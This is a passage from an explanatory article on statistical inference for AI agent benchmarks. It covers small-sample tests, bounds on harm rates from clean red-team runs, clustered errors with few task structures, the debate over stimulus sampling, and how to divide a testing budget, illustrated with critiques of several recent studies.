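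One analysis left out each of the seven domains in turn, trained on the other six, and checked how well the predictions ranked the puzzles in the missing domain. The linear model beat a plain count of the objects in six domains and tied with it in the seventh, and it beat ARC in all seven. If the seven results were independent, a two-sided sign test would give p-values of 0.031 for the comparison with the object count (leaving out the tie) and 0.016 for the comparison with ARC.

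The seven results are not independent, because any two of the training sets share five of their six domains. Something odd about the puzzles in one domain can therefore affect the other six results at once. Mystery-Blocksworld is also nearly a copy of Blocksworld, with the same possible states and moves but meaningless names. It stayed in the training set when Debnath and colleagues left out Blocksworld.

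Training on the other Blocksworld variant seems to have mattered a great deal. In the main experiment, the linear model was trained on only three other domains, and it ranked the puzzles less well than the object count did in both Blocksworld variants. It beat the object count in both only when it could learn from the other variant, although it also had more training domains in that case. Without the two variants, the linear model has four wins and a tie, which is not enough for statistical significance even in a one-sided test.

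The case against ARC is somewhat stronger, since ARC lost even though it could also learn from the twin. But Debnath and colleagues used another domain, Gripper, to decide when to stop training ARC in the main experiment, and they warn against treating the Gripper result as an independent test. Without Gripper, and with the Blocksworld variants counted as one domain, ARC lost in all five domains, which is significant in a one-sided test but not in a two-sided one (p = 0.0625).

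The study's main finding rests on even fewer structures. Across three test domains, a classic planning heuristic that needs no training had an average correlation of 0.93 with the true number of steps, compared with 0.80 for a count of unmet goals. In Logistics, the heuristic and the goal count ranked the puzzles identically, so the heuristic's whole advantage comes from the other two domains, the Blocksworld variants, which are arguably one structure.

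### At least some of the domains tested

A team that has tested five domains can also limit its claim to those five, for example by saying that the tool helps in at least three of them. The team then treats the domains as fixed and only has to establish how many of the observed effects are real.

Counting the domains with a p-value below 0.05 overstates the number with a real difference, as *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) explains. When there is no real difference, each test still has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, so a comparison on 100 independent datasets has a 99.4 per cent chance of at least one. With five datasets the chance is 23 per cent.

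They recommend the partial conjunction test, which the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller published in 2008. The researcher sorts the p-values of the G domains from smallest to largest. The p-value for the claim that at least u domains have a real effect is

p = (G − u + 1) × (the u-th smallest p-value).

The test allows for the possibility that the claim is only just false, with real effects in u − 1 domains. In the worst case, those domains produced the u − 1 smallest p-values, so these p-values are no evidence of a real effect in another domain. *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing* (Wang and Owen, 2015) describes the test as ignoring them and running an ordinary combined test on the rest. If none of the remaining G − u + 1 domains has a real effect, the probability that at least one has a p-value below a given threshold is at most G − u + 1 times that threshold.

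Suppose the five p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.20.

| Claim | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 5 × 0.001 | 0.005 |
| At least 2 of 5 | 4 × 0.004 | 0.016 |
| At least 3 of 5 | 3 × 0.012 | 0.036 |
| At least 4 of 5 | 2 × 0.03 | 0.060 |
| All 5 | 1 × 0.20 | 0.20 |

The results support a real effect in at least three domains, although four have p-values below 0.05. The team can also say which three, because this version of the test limits the chance of naming a domain with no real effect.

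A more powerful version combines the remaining p-values by Fisher's method, which uses their product. Here it gives 0.037 for the claim about four domains, so the team could report an effect in four out of five. But Fisher's method requires independent tests, and the team couldn't use it to name the four domains. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons with no real effects, about two-thirds of them in two correlated groups. Fisher's method wrongly found at least one effect in 23 per cent of the simulations, and the simpler formula did so in 4.6 per cent. The simpler formula is therefore the right choice when domains share templates or test cases.

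For a claim of this kind, the team needs enough tasks within each domain to get small p-values. Adding more domains helps little. A claim about all five domains is especially demanding because each test has to succeed separately. If each test has 80 per cent power, all five succeed only about a third of the time.

The p-values must also come from tests for a difference in the same direction. One example in Dror and colleagues compares two programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on in 23 languages. The p-value was below 0.05 in 11 languages, and the partial conjunction test supported six. The paper lists these six as languages where the program MIMICK did better, but the accuracies it reports show that MIMICK did worse in three of them (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian). Applying the formula to each direction separately supports three languages for each program.

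*Directional replicability* (2025) covers the stricter claim that at least a given number of effects have the same sign. It uses a separate partial conjunction test for each direction. A researcher who has not chosen a direction in advance can double the smaller of the two p-values to be safe, and the paper examines when this doubling is unnecessary.

### Most of the structures that exist

A tool can have a positive average effect and still do harm in many task structures, and a result found in three out of five tested domains doesn't establish what would happen in a sixth. The claim that "the tool helps with nearly every kind of task" is therefore stronger than a claim about the average or about the number of tested domains where the tool helped.

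Suppose a team draws k structures at random and the tool helps in all of them. If the tool helps in a share s of all structures, the probability of this result is sᵏ. The team can rule out any s that makes this probability less than 5 per cent, so the lower bound on s is 0.05^(1/k). The bound is 37 per cent for three structures, 55 per cent for five, 74 per cent for ten and 86 per cent for twenty. It first exceeds one half at five structures, which is why the one-sided sign test also needs five.

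| Share of structures to establish | Structures needed with no exception | Structures needed with one exception |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |

A tool that succeeds in ten out of ten structures could still fail in a quarter of all structures, so this result doesn't establish that it works on "nearly every kind of task". With nine successes out of ten, the lower bound on the success rate drops to 61 per cent. The bound assumes that the structures are a random draw, which few benchmarks can offer, and that the team decided before testing what would count as a success.

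### A behaviour that does not occur

Safety studies often make the opposite claim, that an agent does not do something harmful. If the behaviour never appears in n independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If a study finds no harmful outputs in 520 prompts, the size of the widely used safety benchmark AdvBench, the upper bound is 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174.

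Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses: that the harm rate is p, and that it is only half of p. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ⁿ.

With 520 prompts and p = 1 per cent, this ratio is 0.073, so a clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate and should shift the odds between the two hypotheses by that factor. With p = 0.1 per cent, the ratio is 0.77 and the odds shift by a factor of only 1.3. The table shows how many independent trials, all clean, are needed to reach various standards.

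| Standard | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A system with harm rate p would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The number of trials needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm, so a few hundred prompts can be adequate for common harms but nearly useless for rare ones. It also depends on the second hypothesis. If the alternative to a 1 per cent rate were no harm at all, a tenfold shift would take 230 trials instead of 458.

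In Kaur's comparison at a 1 per cent rate and 520 prompts, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. Both results favour a lower rate, so the figure doesn't mean that a clean run could outweigh a failure. A rate of 1 per cent would produce about five harmful outputs and a rate of 0.5 per cent between two and three, so a single one favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1. When the comparison is between 0.1 per cent and half that rate, a clean result favours the lower rate and a single harmful output favours the higher one, and the harmful output is the stronger evidence.

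All these figures count independent trials. Kaur points out that an expert who tries a hundred prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. Prompts written from the same template cause a similar problem, because reusing templates makes a benchmark more likely to miss a harmful behaviour. Suppose 1 per cent of all templates always trigger the behaviour and the rest never do. A benchmark of 520 prompts from 520 templates would miss it 0.5 per cent of the time, while one of 520 prompts from 20 templates would miss it 82 per cent of the time. The upper bound for the second benchmark should be calculated from its 20 templates, which gives 14 per cent instead of 0.57 per cent.

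Real templates usually lie between these extremes. Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the formula for the bound, because the design effect is only an approximation for variances. A statistical model in which the harm rate varies between templates, such as the beta-binomial, is a better choice.

### CORTEX: 1,000 cases from eight families

In *CORTEX*, Keerthana and Gupta (2026) describe a system that stores an agent's checked solutions for reuse. In their main test, a rule changes and the system has to work out how the change affects a particular person. They made 1,000 synthetic cases from eight families of rules, five about clinical recommendations and three about insurance coverage. They left out each family in turn, kept the general procedure from the others, and tested the system on the missing family. It passed all 1,000 cases.

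| Unit | Result | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Case | 1,000 of 1,000 | 99.7% |
| Family | 8 of 8 | 69% |
| Clinical family | 5 of 5 | 55% |
| Coverage family | 3 of 3 | 37% |

For a claim about new families of rules, the right bound is 69 per cent, because the cases are, in Keerthana and Gupta's words, "repeated variants of eight curated families". The cases are so repetitive that in another of their experiments, after storing the solutions to 250 cases in each field, the system could reuse one of them unchanged for 94 per cent of the later clinical cases and all of the later coverage cases.

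Even the bound of 69 per cent needs some caution. A conventional program, not a language model, applied the rules. The expected answers came from a second program based on the same reading of the source documents, so the test would not have caught a misreading. In the one family where the paper reports a direct comparison, a version without stored experience also passed all 100 cases. The test shows that the procedure runs on new families, but not that the stored experience helps. A separate pilot used a language model, but it had only four held-out cases, from two kinds of rule. All three versions of the system solved all four, which gives a lower bound of 47 per cent counting by case and 22 per cent counting by kind of rule.

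### Why methods for grouped data fail with few groups

Counting each family as one success or failure ignores how well the agent did within it. Clustered standard errors keep that information, but they are too small when there are few families. In the earlier 60-task example with four structures, the clustered standard error was 14.6 points.

The formula measures how far each structure lies from the overall average. That average comes from the same four structures, so it lies closer to them than the true average does. Multiplying the standard error by √(4/3) corrects for this and gives 16.9. The usual multiplier of 1.96 is also too small for a standard error calculated from four numbers, and the t distribution gives 3.18 instead. The two corrections widen the interval from ±29 points to the ±54 given earlier.

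Without them, a test produces too many false positives. The next table gives the actual false-positive rate of a test meant to have a 5 per cent rate, in the favourable case where groups are equal in size and their averages are normally distributed.

| Groups | Actual false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 19% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 7% |
| 50 | 6% |

Many researchers have concluded that about 50 groups are enough. The figure comes from economics, where the groups are often the 50 US states. In one set of simulations, the false-positive rate was about 6 per cent with 50 states and nearly 12 per cent with six. In AI research, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) cite a standard minimum of about 50 groups in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values in language models. They say studies of 11 to 20 models, with each model as a group, have false-positive rates of 8 to 12 per cent, which are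 close to or slightly above the rates in the table.

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, reject any such threshold, including the figure of 42 that one econometrics textbook proposed partly as a joke. Twenty groups can be enough in very favourable cases if the researcher uses the t distribution, but 200 can be too few in unfavourable ones. The number needed depends mostly on how unequal the groups are. About half of all US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so a study of company law that groups firms by state has one group about as large as all the others combined. In a simulation of 201 groups with that imbalance, the false-positive rate approached 50 per cent. DiagnosticIQ has a similar imbalance because many of its questions are about air handling units.

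A comparison between kinds of structure can also fail because one kind has too few structures. Suppose a team wants to know whether deadlines make an agent cut corners, but only one of its 20 structures involves a deadline. The estimate for deadlines then fits that structure perfectly, leaving no visible deviation from which to calculate the estimate's uncertainty. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that the standard error in such cases can easily be too small by a factor of five or more. The team needs more structures with a deadline, since adding structures without one doesn't help.

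Several corrections reduce these problems:

- **One estimate per group.** The researcher estimates the effect separately in each structure and applies the t distribution to the results, as in the section on the average effect. This is simple and works well if the effects are roughly normal, but it is impossible if some structures lack one of the conditions.
- **Leaving out one group at a time.** The standard error comes from how much the estimate changes when each group is missing. MacKinnon and colleagues find this more reliable than the usual formula, sometimes by a wide margin, although it still gives too many false positives when very few groups have the feature of interest.
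- **The wild cluster bootstrap.** The computer creates artificial datasets without an effect by keeping or reversing all the deviations in a group together, at random, and checks how often they give a result as extreme as the real one. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend it as a routine check. With only a few groups, however, its known guarantees depend on what *Randomization Inference* (2024) calls "rather restrictive homogeneity conditions", meaning that the explanatory variables must have similar distributions in every group.

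If these methods disagree, the number or imbalance of the groups is probably distorting at least one of them. Even if they agree, the interval may be too wide to be useful, because a correction can fix the error rate but can't make up for having too few structures. With four groups, there are only 16 ways to keep or reverse the sign of each group's effect. In a simple test based on those patterns, the observed pattern and its exact opposite are always equally extreme, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/16, or 0.125, however large the effect is and however many variants of each structure the team runs.

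## Must the task structures be a random sample?

Most of the minimum numbers in the previous section are valid only if the task structures are drawn at random from the target population. Random sampling requires a list of the population, or at least a procedure that gives every member a known chance of selection. Nobody has a list of all agent tasks. Psychologists have the same problem with the words, pictures and films they use in experiments, and have argued for years about its implications.

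### Random, convenience and deliberate samples

Lists do exist for narrower sets of tasks. A company can draw 50 requests at random from last month's log of what customers asked its agent to do, and the usual formulas then apply to last month's requests. The company doesn't need to know what makes some requests harder than others, because a random draw will tend to include easy and hard requests in about the same proportions as the log.

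A convenience sample consists of whatever tasks are easiest to get, such as public benchmarks. It may be biased, and adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't reduce the bias. Suppose a tool's effect varies between structures with a standard deviation of 10 points, and public benchmarks overstate that effect by 5 points on average. With k structures, the typical error is √(5² + 10²/k), which is 7.1 points with four structures and 5.2 with forty, and never falls below 5. The ordinary standard error with forty structures is only 1.6 points, because it doesn't include the bias.

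In a deliberate sample, the researcher picks tasks that differ in ways that might matter. This can work better than a random sample of the same size. Suppose a tool adds 10 points in every structure with long documents and nothing in the others, and each kind makes up half of the population. The true average is then 5 points. A random sample of four structures will typically miss it by 2.5 points, while a deliberate sample with two of each kind will give exactly 5. But the researcher has to know that document length matters and how common long documents are.

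### Yarkoni's argument

The latest round of the dispute began with *The generalizability crisis* (2020), in which the psychologist Tal Yarkoni argues that a verbal claim and the statistical model behind it must refer to roughly the same set of possible observations. Psychologists nearly always treat their participants as a sample from a larger population, but they rarely treat stimuli, tasks or research sites that way, even when their conclusions plainly extend beyond the ones they used. Yarkoni applies Clark's idea of the fixed-effect fallacy to everything a researcher generalises over.

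Yarkoni's main example is verbal overshadowing, the idea that describing a face makes people worse at recognising it. In a large replication, laboratories around the world showed participants a film of a bank robbery. Some participants then described the robber while others did an unrelated task, and all tried to pick him out of a line-up. The replication had many participants but only one film with one robber.

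Suppose, with made-up figures, that describing the robber lowered correct identifications by 16 points, with a standard error of 2 points. If the effect varies from film to film with a standard deviation of s, the standard error for films in general is √(2² + s²).

| Assumed variation between films, s (points) | Standard error (points) | 95 per cent interval for the average effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
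| 0 | 2.0 | 12 to 20 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 5 to 27 |
| 10 | 10.2 | −4 to 36 |
| 20 | 20.1 | −23 to 55 |

Adding participants would shrink only the 2, which makes little difference in the last two rows. Yarkoni did a similar calculation for the real data and concluded that the replication provides little evidence about verbal overshadowing in general under cautious assumptions, and almost none under realistic ones.

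He had to assume how much the effect varies between films, because nobody can estimate that from a single film. A critic may reasonably prefer the second row to the fourth, but the conventional analysis corresponds to the first row, which also needs justification.

### Stimuli that nobody drew at random

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Yarkoni's article with 38 commentaries, and the title of one, *Random effects won't solve the problem of generalizability*, sums up an obvious objection. A model with random effects treats the films as if they were drawn at random, but a researcher chose them. If the researcher kept the films that gave a clear effect in a pilot study, the average effect will be too high and the variation between films probably too small, and labeling the films "random" in the software won't correct either error.

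The objection is sound, but it doesn't justify the narrower interval, which assumes that the choice of films makes no difference. An interval from hand-picked stimuli is best read as showing how uncertain the average would be if those stimuli were typical draws. The real uncertainty is usually larger for a convenience sample, and can be smaller for a well-designed deliberate sample.

### Trying to refute the claim

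In a review that Yarkoni quotes at length, the psychologist Daniël Lakens argues that researchers start with a general hypothesis rather than deriving one from a sample of stimuli. They propose, for example, that cleanliness makes moral judgements less severe, derive a prediction from this, and try to show that the prediction is false. If the prediction survives, they have corroborated the hypothesis and may keep it for now.

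In the commentary *There is no generalizability crisis* (2022), Lakens and colleagues object that Yarkoni's proposal can't work for the concepts psychologists use, because nobody can define the full set of ways to measure or produce something like "cleanliness". The same is true of "planning" or "tool use" in an agent. In their view, it makes no sense to ask for a random sample from a set nobody can define, and researchers don't need one to refute a claim. A single clear counterexample refutes "the tool helps in every environment", however the researcher found it.

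Yarkoni (2020), in *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)*, answers that this logic covers only failed predictions. The argument "If the theory is true, A will exceed B; A does not exceed B; so the theory is false" is valid, although in practice the prediction also depends on many background assumptions. But psychologists mostly report successes, where the argument becomes "If the theory is true, A will exceed B; A exceeds B; so the theory is true." That argument is invalid, and Yarkoni compares it to inferring that God loves us from the fact that the sky is blue.

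He then tries to repair it. Adding "only if" to the first premise would make the argument valid, but the premise would be false, because other things can also make A exceed B. A probabilistic version is more promising:

1. A significant advantage for A is unlikely unless the theory is true.
2. We observe a significant advantage for A.
3. The theory is probably true.

Yarkoni accepts this reasoning as sensible, provided that the first premise is true. A researcher can't tell whether it is true without some idea of how much the stimuli vary. In the earlier example with nouns and verbs, a false theory that nouns are faster to type would pass about 40 per cent of the time, since half of the false positives would favour nouns.

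Very specific predictions avoid this difficulty. Yarkoni's example is Einstein's 1907 prediction that gravity shifts the wavelength of light, which would have made no sense without his theory. Physicists took nearly 50 years to confirm it. "Our method will improve the agent's score" is a much less specific prediction, since many unrelated things can improve a score.

Lakens and Yarkoni are therefore each right about a different kind of result. Hand-picked tasks can refute a universal claim. When a prediction succeeds, its strength as evidence depends on how easily another choice of tasks could have produced the same result.

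### Deliberate variation, and theory

In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) says that researchers have misunderstood the purpose of choosing stimuli for at least 60 years. He thinks they should choose stimuli to protect internal validity, meaning that the difference they observe comes from the cause they name, and should not aim for an effect size that matches what other stimuli would give. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, his article with Montealegre and Evangelidis, offers two tools. "Mix-and-Match" is a documented procedure for choosing stimuli from defined categories, so that another team could repeat the choice. "Stimulus Plots" show the result for each stimulus, because an average can hide that two odd items produced the whole effect.

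Another approach is to vary a few factors that the researcher believes to be irrelevant and test whether the effect changes with them, which would be an interaction. Baribault and colleagues proposed an approach of this kind in 2018. A team could test its planning tool on tasks with long and short instructions, and check whether the tool helps equally in both. However, interactions are estimated less precisely than average effects. With 400 runs divided equally among the four combinations of tool use and instruction length, and success rates near 50 per cent, the standard error is 5 points for the tool's average effect but 10 points for the difference between its effects with long and short instructions. The team would reliably detect only a difference of 28 points or more, so finding no significant interaction would be weak evidence that instruction length is irrelevant.

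Donkin and colleagues argue in *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2022) that generalisation comes from a theory that explains what the observed cases have in common, rather than from varied settings. They consider relying on many settings especially risky in psychology because people behave differently once they know more. They have a point, since an engineer who understands why a bridge design works can say which new sites are safe, while a list of 30 bridges that are still standing doesn't show whether a site with different soil is safe. But someone still has to test the theory, and a test in one convenient setting would bring back the problem of the single film.

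### Four agent environments

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, faced this problem with agents. They wanted to know which training environments best preserve an agent's abilities elsewhere. Because few agent environments are public, they trained on one at a time and tested on the others. They used four:

- **WebShop**, a simulated online shop where the agent finds a product that matches a request
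- **Sokoban**, a grid puzzle where the agent pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck
- **ALFWorld**, household tasks in text, such as fetching and slicing an apple
- **SciWorld**, longer tasks of a similar kind in a simulated laboratory

The agent was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, trained by reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues ran each experiment three times from each of two starting versions. One version had already had brief training in WebShop. The other had learned from examples in WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. (The first version almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so they left SciWorld out of its tests.)

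Training in one environment usually lowered scores in the others, which is the "tax" of the title. To compare the training environments, Liu and colleagues ranked them by the resulting score in each test environment and added up the ranks, so that a low total is good. They then looked for properties that might explain the order. These are the results for the second starting version:

| Training environment | Average length of a state (characters) | Average steps per attempt | Sum of ranks |
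|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

A "state" is the text that describes the agent's current situation. Liu and colleagues used its length to measure "state information richness" and the number of steps to measure "planning complexity". In their abstract, they report that both "strongly correlate" with generalisation across domains. The rank correlations from the table are 0.4 for length and 0.6 for steps. With four environments, 38 per cent of random orders would match the generalisation ranking at least as well as length does, and 21 per cent would match it at least as well as the number of steps does. Even a perfect match would have a two-sided p-value of 0.083. Liu and colleagues also searched for these properties after they had the ranking, which makes a chance match more likely.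 In the body of the paper, they call this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive", which is fairer than the wording in the abstract.

They then ran an experiment in three of the training environments. They added irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall is blue, to the states in about half of the training attempts, without changing the tasks. They report that the results "causally validate" the importance of richness. The paper's scores allow 15 comparisons between training with and without the extra text. With the extra text, the score in the test environment rose in 11, fell in 3 and stayed the same in 1.

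| Test environment | Comparisons | Average gain (points) | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 4 | 5.3 | −0.2 to 9.8 |
| ALFWorld | 4 | 4.3 | 0.7 to 8.8 |
| SciWorld | 3 | 1.4 | 0 to 2.5 |
| Sokoban | 4 | −0.2 | −2.8 to 2.8 |

The raw scores are more reliable here than the percentages printed beside them. For the first starting version, the paper reports relative gains of 32.6, 35.5 and 42.5 per cent, but applying its own formula to its scores gives about 20, 22 and 30 per cent.

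### What each view would make of the study

On Yarkoni's view, a claim about unseen environments has to treat the test environments as a sample. If each test environment counts as one observation, the average gain is 2.7 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.3 to 6.7, so the study doesn't establish a general benefit. If each of the three training environments counts as one observation instead, the average gains are 1.9, 3.7 and 2.9 points, and the interval runs from 0.5 to 5.1. But that interval ignores the differences between test environments, which a claim about unseen environments has to account for. Liu and colleagues could add environments or limit the claim to these four.

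Liu and colleagues chose their environments for practical reasons, not at random. They needed environments where a small model already had some success, and they rewrote Sokoban's grid as coordinates because an agent of this size had made no real progress with the original format. The starting versions of the agent had already trained on several of the "unseen" environments. The average gain was 3.9 points in the nine comparisons where the agent had some previous training in the test environment, and 1.2 points in the other six. The numbers are too small and noisy to show that this difference is real. But the six comparisons without previous training, which test the claim most closely, come from only two environments, Sokoban and ALFWorld.

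For Lakens and colleagues, the Sokoban row matters most. If the claim is that irrelevant text helps in every new environment, the losses of 2.8 and 1.8 points from the first starting version count against it. The second starting version gained 1.2 and 2.8 points. Whether these results refute the claim depends on how much the three repeats differed and on what Liu and colleagues would have accepted as a failure before they saw the scores. They could also amend the claim, for instance to say that the text helps only where the agent has had some training, and then test the amended version on new data.

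Simonsohn's concern with internal validity raises a different problem with the ranking of training environments. ALFWorld came last, but its training settings also differed. The agent had up to 50 steps per attempt and prompts of at most 2,048 tokens (word fragments), compared with 15 steps and 4,096 tokens in WebShop and Sokoban. These settings, rather than short states, could explain the poor result. The experiment with irrelevant text has much stronger internal validity because it compares each training environment with itself.

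Donkin and colleagues would want an explanation, and Liu and colleagues suggest that irrelevant text forces the agent to pick out what matters, so it relies less on patterns peculiar to one domain. Liu and colleagues could test this even in a single environment by comparing a fixed sentence that appears in every state with text that keeps changing but adds the same number of characters. The fixed sentence should help less, because the agent can easily learn to ignore it. If both help equally, the explanation is probably wrong, however large the average gain is.

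All these views favour publishing the result for each environment and the reasons for choosing it, and none justifies generalising from four environments to agents in general without further argument. They differ most over which environment to test next. If Liu and colleagues could add one more, Yarkoni's argument favours drawing it at random from the widest list they can compile. Lakens's favours the environment where the method seems most likely to fail. Simonsohn's favours one that matches an existing environment except in the length of its states, and Donkin's favours one where the explanation predicts no benefit.

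## How should a fixed testing budget be divided?

A team can spend a fixed budget on more environments, tasks, runs or judges (the people or, more often, language models that mark open-ended answers). Each reduces a different part of the error, so the best division depends on which part is largest and what each item costs.

Suppose a team tests an agent on k structures, with m tasks in each and r runs of each task, and j judges mark every answer. Ignoring interactions, such as a judge who is strict only about certain tasks, the squared standard error of the average score is

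B/k + D/(km) + W/(kmr) + J/j.

B is the variance between structures, D the variance between tasks of the same structure, W the variance between runs of the same task, and J the variance between judges. The E in the earlier formulas combined D and W. If, for example, B = 0.04, D = 0.10, W = 0.07 and J = 0.002, a study with ten structures, six tasks per structure, one run per task and one judge has a standard error of 9.4 percentage points.

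| Change | Terms that halve | New standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 structures | B, D and W | 7.4 |
| 12 tasks per structure | D and W | 8.6 |
| 2 judges | J | 8.9 |
| 2 runs per task | W | 9.1 |

Even an unlimited number of runs would leave a standard error of 8.8 points.

### Generalizability theory and the D-study

The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory in the 1960s and early 1970s for tests of people, whose scores depend on the questions, the marker and the day. A researcher first names the object of measurement, such as a pupil or an AI model, and the conditions that could have been different, which the theory calls facets. A generalizability study, or G-study, then estimates how much variance each facet contributes. A decision study, or D-study, puts those variances into a formula like the one above to calculate how precise other designs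 would be before anyone runs them.

If the aim is to rank models, a task that is equally hard for all of them doesn't affect their ranking. Only interactions matter, such as when a task suits one model better than another. The usual measure is reliability, S/(S + error variance), where S is the variance of the models' true scores. It ranges from 0, when the scores contain only relevant error, to 1, when they contain none.

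In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to 22 agent benchmarks. On nine benchmarks from one public leaderboard, rankings of complete systems had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99. A complete system is a model with its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. Rankings of the models themselves had reliabilities of only 0.15 to 0.84, because some models did better with one scaffold than with another. Testing on infinitely many new tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of these model rankings by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

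Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of using one, raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues put the cost of running everything at more than $47,000. They estimate that running 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost about $8,100 and still give a reliability of 0.71.

The projections are based on little data, since six of the nine benchmarks had only two scaffolds and the others had three. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between two scaffolds' rankings was 0.15, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.58. The advantage of using many benchmarks also depends on the assumption that setting up a new one takes no resources, which is roughly true of public benchmarks but not of one that a team has to build.

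### How many tasks per structure?

A new structure usually costs more than another task from an existing one, because someone has to build the environment, work out a correct solution and write a program to check the result. Raudenbush (1997), in *Statistical Analysis and Optimal Design for Cluster Randomized Trials*, works out the best division for experiments that assign whole groups, such as school classes, to a treatment. The answer matches an older result from survey sampling. If each structure costs C and each task costs c, the best number of tasks per structure is

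m = √((C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

The formula follows from a short calculation:

1. The study costs k(C + mc), and its squared standard error is (B + E/m)/k. Multiplying the two cancels k, so the best m is the one that makes (C + mc)(B + E/m) as small as possible.
2. Only two terms of that product depend on m. One is Bcm, which grows with m, and the other is EC/m, which shrinks.
3. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives m² = (C/c) × (E/B). Since E/B = (1 − ρ)/ρ, this is the formula above.

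If a structure costs 20 times as much as a task, the best number of tasks per structure is about 9 for ρ = 0.2 and about 3 for ρ = 0.7. The table shows what a budget equal to the cost of 600 tasks would buy at that ratio, for an agent that passes 70 per cent of tasks.

| Tasks per structure | Structures | Total tasks | Standard error, ρ = 0.2 (points) | Standard error, ρ = 0.7 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
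| 4 | 25 | 100 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 5.4 | 8.8 |
| 20 | 15 | 300 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 6.8 | 12.2 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 9.3 | 17.2 |

The largest benchmark in the table, with 500 tasks, is the least precise. But the exact number of tasks per structure matters little near the optimum. At ρ = 0.2, any number from 4 to 20 gives nearly the same standard error.

### When are repeated runs worth it?

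If each task counts as a separate structure, the same reasoning gives the best number of runs per task as √((cost of a task / cost of a run) × W/D). *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) estimated these variances by running 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80 per cent of the problems. Unlimited repetition would therefore narrow the interval for new problems by 14 per cent for the median model, and by 23 per cent at most. Repeating runs was worthwhile only when a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs per problem were the best choice only when it cost about 88 times as much.

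Zhou and colleagues still recommend two or three runs per problem in a pilot, because W and D can't be separated with only one run. Their models each wrote a single program at a setting with little randomness. Agents that take dozens of steps may vary more between runs, which would make repeated runs more useful.

Runs also matter more when the claim covers only a fixed list of tasks, because B and D then drop out. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider a list of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, and a budget for only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. They run every task once, then run a random 220 a second time. Disagreements between the two runs of a task indicate how far the missing runs could move the score. In tests on recorded results, this gave narrower intervals than picking 1,100 runs at random for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median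 reduction in width of 31 per cent.

A team can also decide how many times to repeat each task while the evaluation is running. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops repeating a task once its estimate is precise enough. In an evaluation with 200 tasks and ten planned runs of each, the software saved 57 to 97 per cent of the runs and led to the same overall conclusions. A team could use the saved runs to test new structures.

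### Measuring the cost of too few structures

Qiu checked how well the design effect predicts the loss of precision in real results. For GSM-Symbolic, a set of mathematics problems built from templates, Qiu had a small open model answer 20 variants of each template many times, then repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems from the results. The tests had the same mix of difficulty levels but different numbers of templates. The table shows how much the score varied from test to test, and how often two kinds of 95 per cent interval contained the score for the whole pool.

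| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row because its formula doesn't account for the templates. With ten templates, it missed the true score about half the time. A team that compared two versions of a model on different tests of this kind could easily see a 10-point gap where none exists.

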